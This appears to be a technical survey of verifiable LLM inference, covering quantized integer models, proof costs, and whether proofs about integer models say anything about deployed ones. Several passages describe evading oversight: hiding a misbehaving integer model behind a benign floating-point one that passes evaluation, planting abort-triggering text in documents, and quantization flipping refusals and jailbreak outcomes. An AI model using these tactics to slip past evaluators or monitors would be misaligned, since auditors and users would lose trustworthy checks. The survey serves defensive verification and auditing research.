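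The range is so wide partly because the table's input is a square. Activations that differ by a factor of 250 have squares that differ by a factor of about 60,000. Solberg also found that some tokens have far larger activations when they come first in a prompt, and can attend only to themselves, than anywhere in ordinary text. A few such tokens in the calibration data could set the range for all the other tokens.

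A 24-bit table reduced the step in that layer to 0.0039, and none of the sampled inputs rounded to zero. This repaired all four models with the other functions unchanged, as the last row of the earlier table shows. Each table then has 256 times as many entries and takes 64 MiB instead of 256 KiB. Qwen2.5-14B has 97 normalization layers, two in each of its 48 blocks and one at the end. If each layer had its own table, the prover would have to handle 1.6 billion entries. The researchers could not measure how much work this repair adds to a complete proof, because the models that need it were too large for their prover.

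Sable avoids the large table by first separating out the number's scale. It writes the sum of squares as S = 4^E · δ plus a remainder, with δ between 16,384 and 65,535, and uses 1/√S ≈ 2^(−E) / √δ. Only δ goes through the table, which needs 49,152 entries, and the factor 2^(−E) becomes a shift. Dropping the remainder changes S by less than 1 part in 16,384, and therefore changes 1/√S by less than 0.0031%. Rounding the table's output adds at most another 0.0031%. The error is equally small for large and small inputs, much as in floating-point arithmetic. The extra work is a few lookups per row. This precision seems to be enough, since perplexity did not measurably improve when Solberg replaced the normalization of queries and keys in Qwen3-32B with a floating-point version.

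Interpolating between entries is another way to keep a table small. The softmax table in *NanoZK* has 1,024 entries for the exponential on inputs from −8 to 0, because a full table at the desired resolution would have 16,384 rows and leave no room for the other tables. With a spacing of 0.0078, taking the nearest entry would give errors of up to about 0.4%. Linear interpolation would reduce the largest error to 0.0078²/8, or about 0.000008, which is less than one step of the table's 16-bit output.

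Interpolation does not help outside the table's range. *NanoZK* treats every input below −8 as −8, so a score far below −8 gets a weight of 0.00034 instead of practically zero. If one score were far above 255 others, those 255 would together receive about 8% of the attention instead of almost none. This extreme case apparently had little influence, since replacing softmax with the table changed perplexity by less than 0.01% in all six tested combinations of model and dataset.

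### Attribution experiments on Sable

Solberg looked for the source of Sable's accuracy loss by making one step at a time more precise and leaving the others unchanged. The table gives the share of the log-perplexity gap to BF16 that each change removed. A negative figure means the gap grew.

| Change | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-bit queries and keys | 37% | 21% | 145% |
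| Softmax in floating point | −2% | −6% | −35% |
| SiLU with 4 more bits | −1% | −5% | 9% |
| 16-bit up projection | 3% | 8% | −10% |
| Unrounded input to the down projection | not tested | 57% | −16% |
| All tested changes together | 36% | 87% | 45% |

The last three single changes concern the feed-forward part of each layer. In Qwen3-32B, two matrix products, called the gate and up projections, each expand a vector of 5,120 numbers to 25,600. The gate's output passes through a smooth function called SiLU and is then multiplied entry by entry by the up projection's output. The down projection brings the result back to 5,120 numbers.

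On Qwen2.5-32B, only the change to the queries and keys made a clear difference. Using 12 bits for them instead of 8 reduced the perplexity gap from 8.3% to 5.1% and raised top-token agreement from 86.3% to 88.6%. With all four changes, about 63% of the original gap remained. Solberg suspects that the 8-bit activations entering every projection and the 8-bit values in attention are responsible, but did not vary either on this model.

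The softmax result is surprising because Sable's table stores the exponential in steps as large as 1/1,024. But the test windows were 2,048 tokens long, and a coarse softmax could do more harm in a longer text. If 16,000 earlier tokens each had a weight just below 1/2,048 of the top token's, the table would round them all to zero, although together they should outweigh the top token by nearly 8 to 1. Real attention is unlikely to be spread so evenly, but the experiment doesn't rule out a milder version of this problem.

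On Qwen3-32B, rounding the input of the down projection contributes most to the gap. Leaving it unrounded removed 57% of the gap, and rounding it to 9 bits instead of 8 removed 46%. This input is a product of two activations, so its entries probably vary more in size than those of other rows, and a single scale would then suit most of them poorly. Solberg tried to even out the sizes by giving each channel its own power-of-two scale, but that made the gap several times larger.

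The figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B are harder to interpret because the gap was only 2.0% on the 24 windows used for the Qwen3 models, and most of the uncertainty intervals extend tens of percentage points in each direction. Removing 145% of the gap means perplexity ended up about 0.9% below the original's. All the changes together removed less than the queries and keys alone, which could not happen if each step just added its own loss, so errors from different steps must partly cancel or reinforce each other. Agreement rates would have been more informative than perplexity for this model.

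### A better split between queries and keys

In Sable, queries and keys lose precision because every attention head in every layer shares one lookup table for the exponential, which requires all attention scores to have the same scale. A score is a sum of products of query and key entries, so its scale is the query scale times the key scale. With power-of-two scales, the exponents of those two scales must therefore add up to the same constant in every head and layer.

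The head with the largest range determines that constant. Most other heads could use finer scales, but their exponents must still reach the required total, so the program has to make their queries or keys coarser than necessary. Solberg's earlier version applied all of this extra coarsening to the keys, which left them with about 2 of their 8 bits in most Qwen3 layers.

Suppose the excess is 6 bits and the queries and keys are otherwise alike. Each extra bit of coarseness doubles the rounding error and so quadruples its mean square. Putting all 6 bits on the keys gives a mean-square error in the score proportional to 4^0 + 4^6 = 4,097. Splitting them evenly gives 4^3 + 4^3 = 128, about 32 times smaller. The newer program uses the calibration text to estimate this error for each group of heads and picks the best split.

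| Model | Perplexity gap before | After | Share of gap removed | Agreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.6% | 6.6% | 23% | 79.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.1% | 1.9% | 53% | 85.3% | 88.7% |

The new split adds no work for the prover because it changes only the calibration constants. Solberg did not apply it to Qwen2.5-32B, where the keys still take the whole excess. The new split might therefore achieve some of the 37% recovery that wider queries and keys give on that model, without adding to the prover's work.

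### What extra bits cost

Lower precision saves memory and time on a conventional server, but it may save almost nothing in proving. To measure this, Yoon and colleagues extended DeepProve, the proof system of Gailly and colleagues, to let them set each precision separately. They proved GPT-2 models on 16-token inputs.

| Weights and activations | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
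| 16-bit and 16-bit | 104.5 s | 222.4 s | 525.6 s |
| 8-bit and 16-bit | 102.7 s | 221.2 s | 524.6 s |
| 16-bit and 8-bit | 106.3 s | 228.3 s | 545.6 s |

Halving the width of the weights saved less than 2%, and halving the width of the activations made the proofs slightly slower. An 8-bit integer and a 16-bit integer each take one field element, and the prover performs the same number of multiplications and lookups on either. For models like these, there is little reason to accept the accuracy loss of 8 bits.

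Reducing the GELU and exponential tables of GPT-2 Small from 16 to 8 bits did not speed up proving either, which still took about 103 to 105 seconds. Proving the tables themselves had taken only 1.3 seconds, and the number of lookups did not change. Increasing both kinds of table to 24 bits raised the total to 265.5 seconds, with nearly all of the increase coming from GELU. Proving took 248.4 seconds when only the GELU tables were 24-bit, and 120.5 seconds when only the exponential table was. This is probably because each of the 12 layers has its own GELU table, calibrated to its own range, while all the layers share one exponential table.

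Large tables should add proportionally less work to longer proofs, because the work a table requires does not grow with the number of tokens. The GPT-2 proofs made about 17 million lookups, roughly the number of entries in a single 24-bit table. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen3-32B makes 139 billion lookups into one shared table of 67 million rows, so the table is a negligible part of the work.

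Extra bits add no proving work until a sum no longer fits in the field and has to be split over several field elements. Sable's 31-bit field therefore limits its matrix products to 8-bit inputs almost everywhere. In the down projection of Qwen3-32B, 9-bit inputs with 8-bit weights just fit. The 25,600 products can add up to 25,600 × 255 × 127, or about 0.83 billion, and the rounding proof needs another 1.08 billion. The total of 1.91 billion is below the prime of 2.13 billion, but 10-bit inputs would raise it to 2.74 billion, which is too large.

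The 9-bit version is thus provable with Sable's existing methods and would remove nearly half of that model's perplexity gap, but Solberg did not adopt it. In a test with the older calibration, the 9-bit version improved perplexity and the MMLU score but lowered the GSM8K score, and Solberg could not separate that drop from the effect of a change in answer style.

Wider queries and keys take more work to prove. With 12 bits, attention scores can reach 2^30, but the exponential table accepts inputs only up to 2^23, so the prover would have to round every score before looking it up. The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. Qwen2.5-32B, which has 40 heads in each of 64 layers, has about 21 billion scores for 4,096 tokens and 344 billion for 16,384.

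| Change to Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens | Share of perplexity gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-bit queries and keys | 1.30 times | 1.68 times | 37% |
| 16-bit attention probabilities | 1.15 times | 1.35 times | none expected |
| Both | 1.45 times | 2.02 times | about 37% |

The entries for attention probabilities rely on the floating-point softmax experiment, which brought no gain even though it used more precision than 16 bits. For the queries and keys, the estimates imply that proving time would rise from 92.5 seconds to about 120 for the shorter text, and from 398 seconds to about 670 for the longer one. These ratios are rough because they come from a proving-time model whose predictions were only 41% to 64% of Sable's actual times.

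## What a proof about the integer model establishes about the deployed one

A customer who holds a valid proof knows what the integer model outputs, but usually wants to know about the model the provider deploys. Drawing a conclusion about the deployed model from the proof requires four premises.

1. The proof verifies, so the reply is the integer model's output on this prompt with the committed weights.
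2. The committed weights are the stated conversion of the weights that evaluators tested.
3. The integer model and the floating-point model give the same reply to this prompt.
4. The deployed system runs the floating-point model.

If all four conditions hold, the reply is the deployed model's reply. Cryptography secures only the link between the reply and the committed weights. Outsiders can check the conversion if the original weights are public. The integer model and the deployed model rarely give the same long reply. The customer also cannot see which program the provider runs.

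Anthropic states that a provider can prove which model produced each response. This is true of FlashProve if "the model" means the integer function built from the 4-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick. For it to be true of the 16-bit Maverick, the other premises must hold too.

### How each premise can fail

Soundness protects a customer only if the verifier program implements the protocol that the security proof covers. FlashProve exists as a paper, as a protocol written in the proof assistant Lean, and as running code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that its developers do not promise that the three match. They supply a slow verifier written in Lean, which provably accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, and a fast one written in C++, which gave the same verdict as the Lean verifier on every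 test proof. The prover has no such formal check, but that matters less for soundness, which has to hold against even a malicious prover.

The client also has to know exactly which prompt the proof covers. Sable's statement is about a sequence of tokens, so Solberg requires the client to convert its own text into tokens and to see the whole sequence, including any system prompt (the operator's instructions that precede the user's message). If the provider hides the system prompt, the proof covers a different prompt from the one the client can see, so the client has to reject it. A service with a confidential system prompt therefore cannot use Sable as built.

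A commitment fixes a set of weights but doesn't show where they came from. For an open-weight model, anyone can run Sable's published conversion program on the BF16 checkpoint and compare the resulting commitment and table digest with the published ones. For a closed model, only someone with access to the original weights can do this. An evaluator with that access during testing could recompute the commitment and sign it, or the provider could prove the conversion once, in zero knowledge, when it releases the model. The check has to include the calibration constants, since two calibrations of the same Qwen3 checkpoint differed by up to 3 points on MMLU.

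A correct conversion can produce a model that behaves differently from the original, because many floating-point networks round to the same integers. In the earlier example with a scale of 0.00567, every weight between about 0.309 and 0.3146 becomes 55. A malicious developer could start with an integer model that misbehaves on certain prompts, then search the floating-point networks that round to it for one that behaves well on those prompts. Evaluators would test the floating-point network and confirm that the committed weights were correctly converted from it, but customers would get the integer model that misbehaves.

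Cryptography does not help establish that the integer model and the floating-point model agree. Small image classifiers agree with their integer versions on nearly every input, but Sable's integer models and their originals would very rarely give the same 100-token reply. The premise that the two models agree is also imprecise, because the floating-point model can give different replies to the same prompt in different batches. A more realistic premise would be that the floating-point model might have given the proved reply, which is a much weaker claim.

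A high average agreement rate doesn't show that the two models agree on a particular prompt, since someone may have chosen that prompt to make them disagree. Suppose the integer and floating-point models agree on 99% of loan applications, and the provider wants a proof that the model approved a certain applicant. The provider can reword the application until the integer model approves it and the floating-point model refuses it. If rewordings behaved like typical applications, the provider would find a disagreement after about 100 attempts, and probably fewer for a borderline application.

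For a single proved reply, it makes no difference which program the provider ran, because the customer has received the reply that the integer model gives. It does matter when someone uses proved replies to judge unproved ones, since a provider could run the committed model for an auditor's prompts and a cheaper model for everyone else's. To prevent this, the auditor can wait until the provider has sent its replies and then demand proofs for a random selection. If 1% of replies came from another model, 300 randomly chosen replies would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the provider can prove all its honest replies, which depends on the model it serves.

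### Serving the integer model

If the provider serves the integer model, the proved function and the deployed function are the same, so agreement with the floating-point model no longer matters for the proof. One drawback is that the integer model is slower. At a batch size of 32, Solberg's serving engine generated 428.5 tokens per second with the integer model and 542.0 with FP8, so the same traffic would take about 26% more GPU time.

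The speed penalty depends heavily on how well the engine suits the model. With 4,096-token prompts, Qwen3-32B runs at 412 tokens per second in a batch of 32 and at 26.6 for a single request. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs at only 131 and 5.0, even though it uses about a tenth as many weights per token, because the engine computes its experts with an exact integer routine written for the prover. That routine is inefficient when the model generates one token at a time, so one written for that purpose would probably be faster. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as much computing time as serving for Qwen2.5-32B, but a provider that proves only a few replies on request would still have to serve every reply with the slower engine.

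Sable's integer model has no defined output for some prompts, because some of its steps accept only a fixed range of values and have no rule for values outside it. For example, the input to a dense model's SiLU table must lie between −16,384 and 16,384. If a prompt produces a value outside that range, the function is undefined and an honest prover has to abort. The running sum that each layer adds its result to does have such a rule: a value that grows too large is held at the end of the 24-bit range.

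The client can confirm that an abort was genuine by evaluating the integer function, but only if the weights are open. If they are secret, the client could not tell whether the abort was genuine or the provider preferred not to prove that reply. The provider also needs a policy for prompts that cause aborts. If it answers them with the floating-point model and no proof, anyone who can find such prompts can get replies from a model that the commitment does not cover. If it refuses to answer, someone could plant such text in a web page or document to stop the model from replying to users who ask about that page or document. An abort rate measured on ordinary text would not show how easily an attacker can cause an abort.

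The larger difficulty is that existing evaluations were run on the floating-point model, which customers no longer receive. Small changes in knowledge scores don't guarantee small changes in safety-relevant behaviour. Sable's version of Qwen3-32B, for example, lost little accuracy on MMLU but switched answer style on many mathematics problems. The first few words of a reply largely determine its style, and often also whether the model refuses a request. Evaluators should therefore measure refusals directly, although the mathematics result doesn't show that refusals change too.

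Suppose a safety test contains 1,000 harmful requests, of which the floating-point model refuses 990 and the integer model refuses 985. The refusal rates differ by only half a percentage point, but the two models could behave differently on 5 to 25 requests. If they differ on 25, the integer model refuses all ten requests that the floating-point model complied with and complies with 15 that it refused. A developer who had added filters for the ten known failures would have covered none of the 15 new ones.

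Such changes are most likely where the model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) often fall in that region, because people adjust them until the model complies. A test made of plainly harmful requests, which the model refuses by a wide margin, could therefore miss most of the effect. If 2.5% of responses change between refusal and compliance, the test also needs about 6,200 prompts, by Singh's formula, to show that the two refusal rates are within half a percentage point of each other.

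Rare behaviour can change even if the two models have identical scores, because Sable also rounds the probabilities it uses for random sampling. It gives the most likely token a weight of 4,096 and rounds every other token's weight to a whole number. Suppose the floating-point model starts its response to a dangerous request with a refusal 99% of the time and with "Sure" once in 10,000. The weight of "Sure" would be 0.41, which rounds to zero, so the integer model would never start that way. If the original frequency were 1.3 in 10,000, the weight would be 0.54, which rounds to 1, and "Sure" would appear about 2.4 times in 10,000. An evaluator who estimates rare failures by sampling the floating-point model many thousands of times could therefore overestimate or underestimate the served model's failure rate.

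Evaluators who test the integer model do not need to trust the conversion, because the committed model is the one they tested. This also solves a problem that Pogorelec describes, that an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one being served. The evaluator can require proofs during testing and check that customers' proofs refer to the same commitment and the same table digest. Any change to the weights, scales or tables changes one of these values, so the evaluator knows to test again. However, every recalibration, even one that improves accuracy, creates a model for which the earlier results may no longer hold.

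### Serving floating point and proving afterwards

Most providers would probably prefer to keep their existing servers and produce proofs later. The reply then comes from the floating-point model, but the proof is about the integer model, so the provider can prove an honest reply only when both models give the same one.

Solberg explains that under FlashProve's default policy, each proof covers a single token, the one the integer model scores highest after a given window of text. A provider would need 200 proofs to cover a 200-token reply. Each proof is about 18.8 MB, and the prover takes 223 seconds to produce a batch of 24 with 1,024-token windows. The full set would total about 3.8 GB and take about half an hour on one H100 GPU.

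Many of those proofs would also fail. At the disagreement rates FlashProve measured, a provider that honestly serves the 16-bit model and always chooses its top token could not prove roughly one token in 15 on one set of text and one in 11 on the other. If failures were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would pass at every position. A provider that samples tokens at random, as most chat services do, would fail more often because some of its tokens are neither model's top choice.

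An optional policy covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser criterion than greedy choice. A simple criterion of this kind would accept any token whose score is within some tolerance of the integer model's highest score. To see how large the tolerance has to be, let z be the floating-point scores and z′ the integer scores. Let a be the token that the server chose, and b the integer model's top token. Then

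z′_b − z′_a = (z_b − z_a) + [(z′_b − z_b) − (z′_a − z_a)].

The server chose a because a had the highest floating-point score, so the first bracket is zero or negative. The gap is therefore at most the second bracket, which is the quantization error in the difference between the two scores. If this error never exceeds e, a tolerance of e accepts every honest greedy token. It also accepts every other token whose score is within e of the highest, whichever model produced it.

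Sable's integer models had errors of around 2 nats on the margins of MMLU answers. A tolerance of 2 nats would accept any token at least 13.5% as probable as the top one, and with errors that large it would still reject some honest tokens. A tolerance of 4 nats would reject fewer honest tokens, but it would accept any token at least 1.8% as probable as the top one. If one position in five had two acceptable tokens, a 100-token reply would have about a million acceptable versions, and some could differ in whether they say "can" or "cannot".

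A provider could exploit this by writing the reply with a small model, then running the large model on the result to find tokens outside the tolerance. It would replace the first such token, let the small model continue from there, and repeat. With an exact greedy test, this is ordinary speculative decoding, and the customer loses nothing because the final text is the large model's own. A loose test lets the small model's tokens stay wherever they are plausible enough under the large model.

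The loose test would be even worse at detecting lower precision. On Qwen2.5-32B, FP8 changed the top token at 4.5% of positions, which is less than FlashProve's disagreement with the 16-bit Maverick. The models are different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a test loose enough to allow for FlashProve's disagreement would probably also accept most replies from an FP8 version. A customer who paid for 16-bit inference could not rely on that test. FlashProve also doesn't check where a reply ends, so a provider can cut a reply short and prove what remains as a complete answer.

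Keeping the strict test and accepting occasional failures has its own drawbacks. If customers get used to 1% of honest replies having no proof, a provider can send replies from another model 1% of the time and blame rounding. Song also points out that failures leak private information. Whether a proof exists depends on hidden activations, so any failure rate above zero eventually lets an observer learn something about them. For example, if a service could be running one of two secret system prompts, and only one of them makes proofs fail 1% of the time, 300 requests would usually reveal which prompt it is running.

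Song's alternative system, FlashProve-Next, is meant to prove replies from the provider's ordinary floating-point server. It checks randomly chosen parts of the computation and allows for rounding error in each. Computation or tokens that break the rules can go undetected if their share stays below a set threshold. At the default threshold of 50%, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lower thresholds require more checks.

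| Threshold for bad computation or tokens | Random checks per proof | Proving work compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Song defends the default by arguing that cheating for profit usually makes much of the computation wrong. If a provider routes a request to a cheaper model, almost all of the computation for that reply is wrong. Quantizing every matrix product makes 68% of the computation count as wrong, or 100% under a stricter accounting rule that the system uses. Replacing 49% of the tokens would require keeping both models in memory and would save less than half the computation.

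That argument is reasonable for a provider trying to save money, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who tampers with the token stream, another threat Anthropic lists. Removing the word "not" from a long reply can reverse its meaning, and even at a threshold of 10%, the guarantee would not cover such a change. Song explicitly excludes small edits of this kind from what the system protects against.

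### Proofs about a property of the model

Some proofs concern a property of the model, such as its robustness, rather than a particular answer given to a customer. Zhong and colleagues use their system PANDA to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. Their example is a hospital whose model predicts a patient's risk from a description of symptoms. A buyer wants assurance that a typing error won't change the prediction, but the hospital cannot reveal the weights because they might expose patients' data.

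For an input x₀, a predicted class c and another class t, the claim is that

f_t(x) ≤ f_c(x) for every x whose entries are all within ε of those of x₀,

where f_t and f_c are the scores of the two classes. PANDA relies on an existing method called CROWN. For each neuron, CROWN finds the range of values that can reach it and encloses the activation function between two straight lines over that range. Combining the lines layer by layer gives an upper bound u on f_t(x) − f_c(x). If u is zero or negative, class t cannot overtake class c anywhere in the permitted region. The prover searches for suitable lines outside the proof and then proves that they enclose the function, which takes much less work than proving the search. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, the proof takes 5 minutes to produce and 10 seconds to check.

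All of this happens in integer arithmetic. In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues state that their proofs do not guarantee the result over real or floating-point numbers, and they measure a drift of single-digit percentages. Quantizing the weights produces a slightly different network, and the calculation of the bound is also rounded. CROWN's guarantee is proved for real arithmetic, so it no longer follows if rounding makes an upper bound slightly too low.

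The effect of a drift of a few percent depends on the size of the bound. If the integer calculation gives u = −0.40, a 5% error in u still leaves it at or below −0.38, and the conclusion stands. But if u is the difference between two quantities near 10, a 5% error in either could shift u by 0.5 and make it positive. These cases look the same if the proof reports only "robust", so the provider would do better to prove that u is below zero by more than the drift. Interval analysis, which tracks the largest possible rounding error, could show how far below zero u has to be.

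Testing agreement on sample inputs is much less useful for robustness claims than for replies. A robustness claim covers infinitely many inputs, and a single exception makes it false. Two networks could agree on every image in a test set even though only one of them has an exception near x₀. The customer also has no reply to compare with the deployed model's behaviour, so a conversion error could go unnoticed indefinitely.

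In their case study on governance, Yoon and colleagues test for a different kind of property, whether a text was in a model's training data. Their test, Min-K%, takes the K% of the text's tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities and averages their log probabilities. A text that the model was not trained on usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, so a high average suggests that the text was in the training data. With a proof, a provider could show an auditor that it computed this statistic correctly without revealing the weights.

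Quantization can change the verdict. Suppose a passage has 10 tokens, K is 20, and the auditor counts averages above −5.6 as evidence of membership. In the floating-point model, the two lowest log probabilities are −6.0 and −5.0, so the average is −5.5 and the passage counts as training data. In the integer model, they are −6.4 and −5.1, so the average is −5.75 and the passage does not count. Both computations are correct, and the provider can prove the integer one. A provider that chooses its conversion after learning which texts are in dispute could try several precisions or calibrations and commit to the one with the most convenient result. The auditor should therefore insist on the commitment before naming any texts.

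Agreement with the floating-point model matters less here, however, because the auditor wants to learn about the training data, which is the same for both models. The integer model is adequate if its scores separate texts that were in the training data from texts that were not, even if those scores differ from the floating-point model's. The auditor can set the threshold by running the integer model on texts of both kinds. A uniform shift in scores from quantization would then do no harm, but added noise would still make the test less accurate. The auditor should not reuse the floating-point model's threshold without this check. A 12-bit version is also riskier than a 16-bit one, since it changes more of the lowest-probability positions.

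### Which model a proof should be about

Solberg holds that the provider must serve the exact function the proof covers, because a statement that tolerates small numerical differences does not determine the reply. In Solberg's words, approximate checks of a floating-point computation "answer a different question". Sable's exact definition also makes it possible to prove how the model sampled its words and why the reply ended where it did. On this view, the gap between the integer model and its BF16 original is an ordinary product-quality issue. Providers already serve FP8 versions that differ from the checkpoint, and customers judge them by benchmark results.

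Song objects that this requires providers to change what they serve for the sake of the proof. Song argues that they should instead commit to the model they actually run, in its native format and with its usual optimizations, rather than to a reference model "invented for the proof". Yoon and colleagues consider a proof meaningless in practice if quantization substantially degrades the model. That judgment is too strong when a provider serves the integer model and has it evaluated, because the proof then describes exactly what customers get, whatever its quality. The judgment is much more convincing when the provider serves a different model from the one it proves.

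The right choice depends partly on the threat. A statement about the floating-point server that allows some numerical error is enough for a customer who suspects that a routing service is substituting a much cheaper model, but a customer who needs to know that nobody has altered a word needs an exact statement. For now, getting one usually means accepting an integer model that is somewhat slower and, in Sable's case, less accurate than FP8.

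*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) challenges Solberg's assumption that floating-point inference has no definite answer to prove. It argues that the apparent randomness comes from rounding decisions that software can predict and reproduce by simulating the GPU. The paper considers international AI agreements under which inspectors rerun a facility's computations on their own machines, with the software its owners claim to use. An inspector could then treat any difference in the output as evidence of a false claim, with no allowance for rounding. But rerunning a model requires its weights, which customers of a closed model do not have.

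## Whether the divergence can be bounded

Test results cover only the inputs tested, but three kinds of guarantee could extend to others. A region bound limits how much the two models can differ on any input in a given set, such as all images within three grey levels per pixel of a particular photograph. A single-input check establishes that the models agree on one given prompt. A rate bound limits how often they disagree on inputs drawn at random from some distribution.

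These guarantees cover different inputs. A region bound holds for every input in the region, including any that an attacker chose. A rate bound of 1% doesn't guarantee agreement on any particular prompt, because that prompt may be in the 1% where the models diverge. Agreement on one prompt doesn't guarantee agreement on any other.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

A region bound starts from a worst-case calculation. A layer of the ideal real-valued network turns a vector x into φ(Wx), where W is the weight matrix and φ is an activation function such as ReLU (the bias is left out here for simplicity). The integer model has rounded weights W̃, and its input x̃ already contains errors from earlier layers. Before the activation function, the two results differ by

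W̃x̃ − Wx = W̃(x̃ − x) + (W̃ − W)x.

The term W̃(x̃ − x) is the incoming error multiplied by the quantized weights, and (W̃ − W)x is new error from rounding the weights. Rounding the activations and looking values up in a table also add new error.

Let e be the largest error in any entry of a vector. The weights can multiply it by at most the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W̃. This number is the layer's gain, g. ReLU cannot increase a difference, because |max(0, u) − max(0, v)| is never more than |u − v|. If f is the most fresh error that the layer can add, then

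e after the layer ≤ g · (e before the layer) + f.

Starting from identical inputs, n layers with the same g and f give

e ≤ f · (1 + g + g² + … + g^(n−1)) = f · (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1).

The table shows this bound for a gain of 2 and two levels of fresh error.

| Layers | Fresh error 2^−10 | Fresh error 2^−20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1.0 |

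With a gain of 2 per layer, each extra layer doubles the bound, and each extra bit of precision halves it. In general, a layer with gain g uses up log₂ g bits. Real gains can be much larger than 2. A row of 5,120 weights, the width of Qwen3-32B's layers, has a gain of 51 if the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01. Offsetting one such matrix product in each of 64 layers would take about 360 extra bits, more than a 254-bit field can hold.

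### Why actual errors are smaller

Sable's models have 48 or 64 layers and use 8-bit matrix products, yet their answer margins on MMLU were typically off by only about 2 nats. The recurrence would allow errors many orders of magnitude larger, mainly because it does not account for cancellation.

A gain of 51 requires all 5,120 incoming errors to have the full size e and the sign that makes each error's product with its weight positive. If the errors are instead independent, average zero and have a typical size of e, their weighted sum has a typical size of 0.01 × √5,120 × e, or about 0.7e, so the typical error shrinks while the worst-case bound grows. The recurrence can also exceed the error that any input could produce, because usually no single pattern of errors is the worst for every row of the matrix.

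Normalization also limits errors. RMSNorm scales every vector with d entries to a length of about √d before applying its learned weights. Two such vectors can be at most 2√d apart, which is 143 for d = 5,120, so an error bound of 1,000 on one entry is looser than the limit normalization already guarantees. If a layer doubles both the values and their errors, normalization scales both back down.

Normalization can amplify errors when its input is small. Dividing by a root mean square of 0.01 multiplies every incoming error by 100. How much a normalization layer amplifies errors therefore depends on the prompt.

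Attention has the same problem. A score is a product of a query q and a key k, and errors δq and δk change it by

q·δk + k·δq + δq·δk.

An ordinary layer multiplies each error by a fixed weight, but attention multiplies it by another activation. Softmax also makes the effect of an error depend on the attention scores. Suppose attention averages two earlier tokens with the values 10 and −10, weighted by softmax. If their scores are equal, raising the first by 0.1 moves the output from 0 to about 0.5. If the first score is already 10 higher, the same change moves the output by less than 0.0001.

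Normalization bounds the queries and keys, so attention has a worst-case gain, but that gain must cover the least favourable prompt. A mixture of experts is even harder to bound. When the last expert that Qwen3-30B-A3B selects for a token and the first it rejects are almost tied, an arbitrarily small error can swap them and make the output jump, so no finite gain applies near the tie.

### Tracking the difference between two networks

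Several tools get tighter bounds by analysing the two networks together. Suppose a neuron outputs x, which lies between 0 and 1, and its quantized copy outputs 0.99x. Bounding the outputs separately gives ranges of 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.99, so the quantized output minus the original could be anywhere from −1 to 0.99. Tracking the difference directly gives −0.01x, which lies between −0.01 and 0.

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) credits this approach to ReluDiff, a 2020 tool by Paulsen and colleagues. ReluDiff takes two networks with the same layout and computes an interval that bounds their difference, layer by layer. If the final interval is too wide, it splits the input region into smaller pieces and tries again. NeuroDiff, a later tool from the same group, computes tighter intervals. Both tools can handle rounded weights, but not the rounded activations that a fully integer model also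 needs.

QEBVerif accounts for that rounding by adding half a step of error in each direction to the decomposition above at each layer. It then handles the activation function by cases. Over a given region, a ReLU neuron in the original can be always active, always inactive or either. Its quantized copy has six possibilities because it also clips values at an upper limit, which makes 18 combinations.

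A small network from the paper shows how much the method gains. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and its quantized version uses 4-bit weights. The inputs are integers from 6 to 12 and from 3 to 9, so one can also run both networks on all 49 combinations.

| Method | Largest difference allowed or found |
|---|---|
| Output ranges computed separately, then subtracted | 0.354 |
| Difference tracked layer by layer | 0.245 |
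| Both networks run on all 49 inputs | 0.152 |

The layer-by-layer bound is still 1.6 times the true maximum because interval arithmetic doesn't track when two quantities depend on the same input. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, it puts x − x between −1 and 1. QEBVerif's symbolic version instead describes each neuron by linear expressions in the network's inputs, much as CROWN does, so shared terms cancel before it computes numeric bounds.

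If neither version proves the bound, QEBVerif encodes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then searches the input region for an input on which their outputs differ by at least the bound. This step is complete, meaning that with enough time it either proves the bound or finds a counterexample.

### Results for small networks

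Zhang and colleagues tested fully connected ReLU networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons. For each of the five networks that classify MNIST digits, they took 30 test images and allowed every pixel to change by up to 3 of its 255 grey levels. They then tried to prove that the predicted class's score would differ by less than 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8, which makes 150 tasks per network. The table gives the number proved at 8 bits without the solver, with the average width of the resulting interval in brackets.

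| Hidden layers | Separate ranges | Difference, intervals | Difference, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 64 (7.95) | 135 (0.89) | 136 (1.02) |
| 2 of 100 neurons | 0 (24.58) | 66 (5.99) | 108 (2.14) |
| 3 of 100 neurons | 0 (55.42) | 0 (40.84) | 86 (3.48) |
| 2 of 512 neurons | 1 (32.43) | 50 (8.99) | 128 (2.39) |
| 4 of 1,024 neurons | 0 (226.1) | 0 (226.1) | 27 (6.20) |

With interval tracking, the bounds widen almost sevenfold with each added layer of 100 neurons, as the recurrence predicts for a large gain. With symbolic tracking, they widen by about a factor of two. Adding layers seems to do more harm than widening them, since the network with two layers of 512 neurons was easier than the one with three layers of 100.

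Quantization did not reduce the largest network's test accuracy, despite the network's low score. Its 8-bit version classified 98.01% of test digits correctly, compared with 97.97% for the original. Some of the 123 unproved bounds may be false, but the analysis can't distinguish those from true bounds that it is too imprecise to prove.

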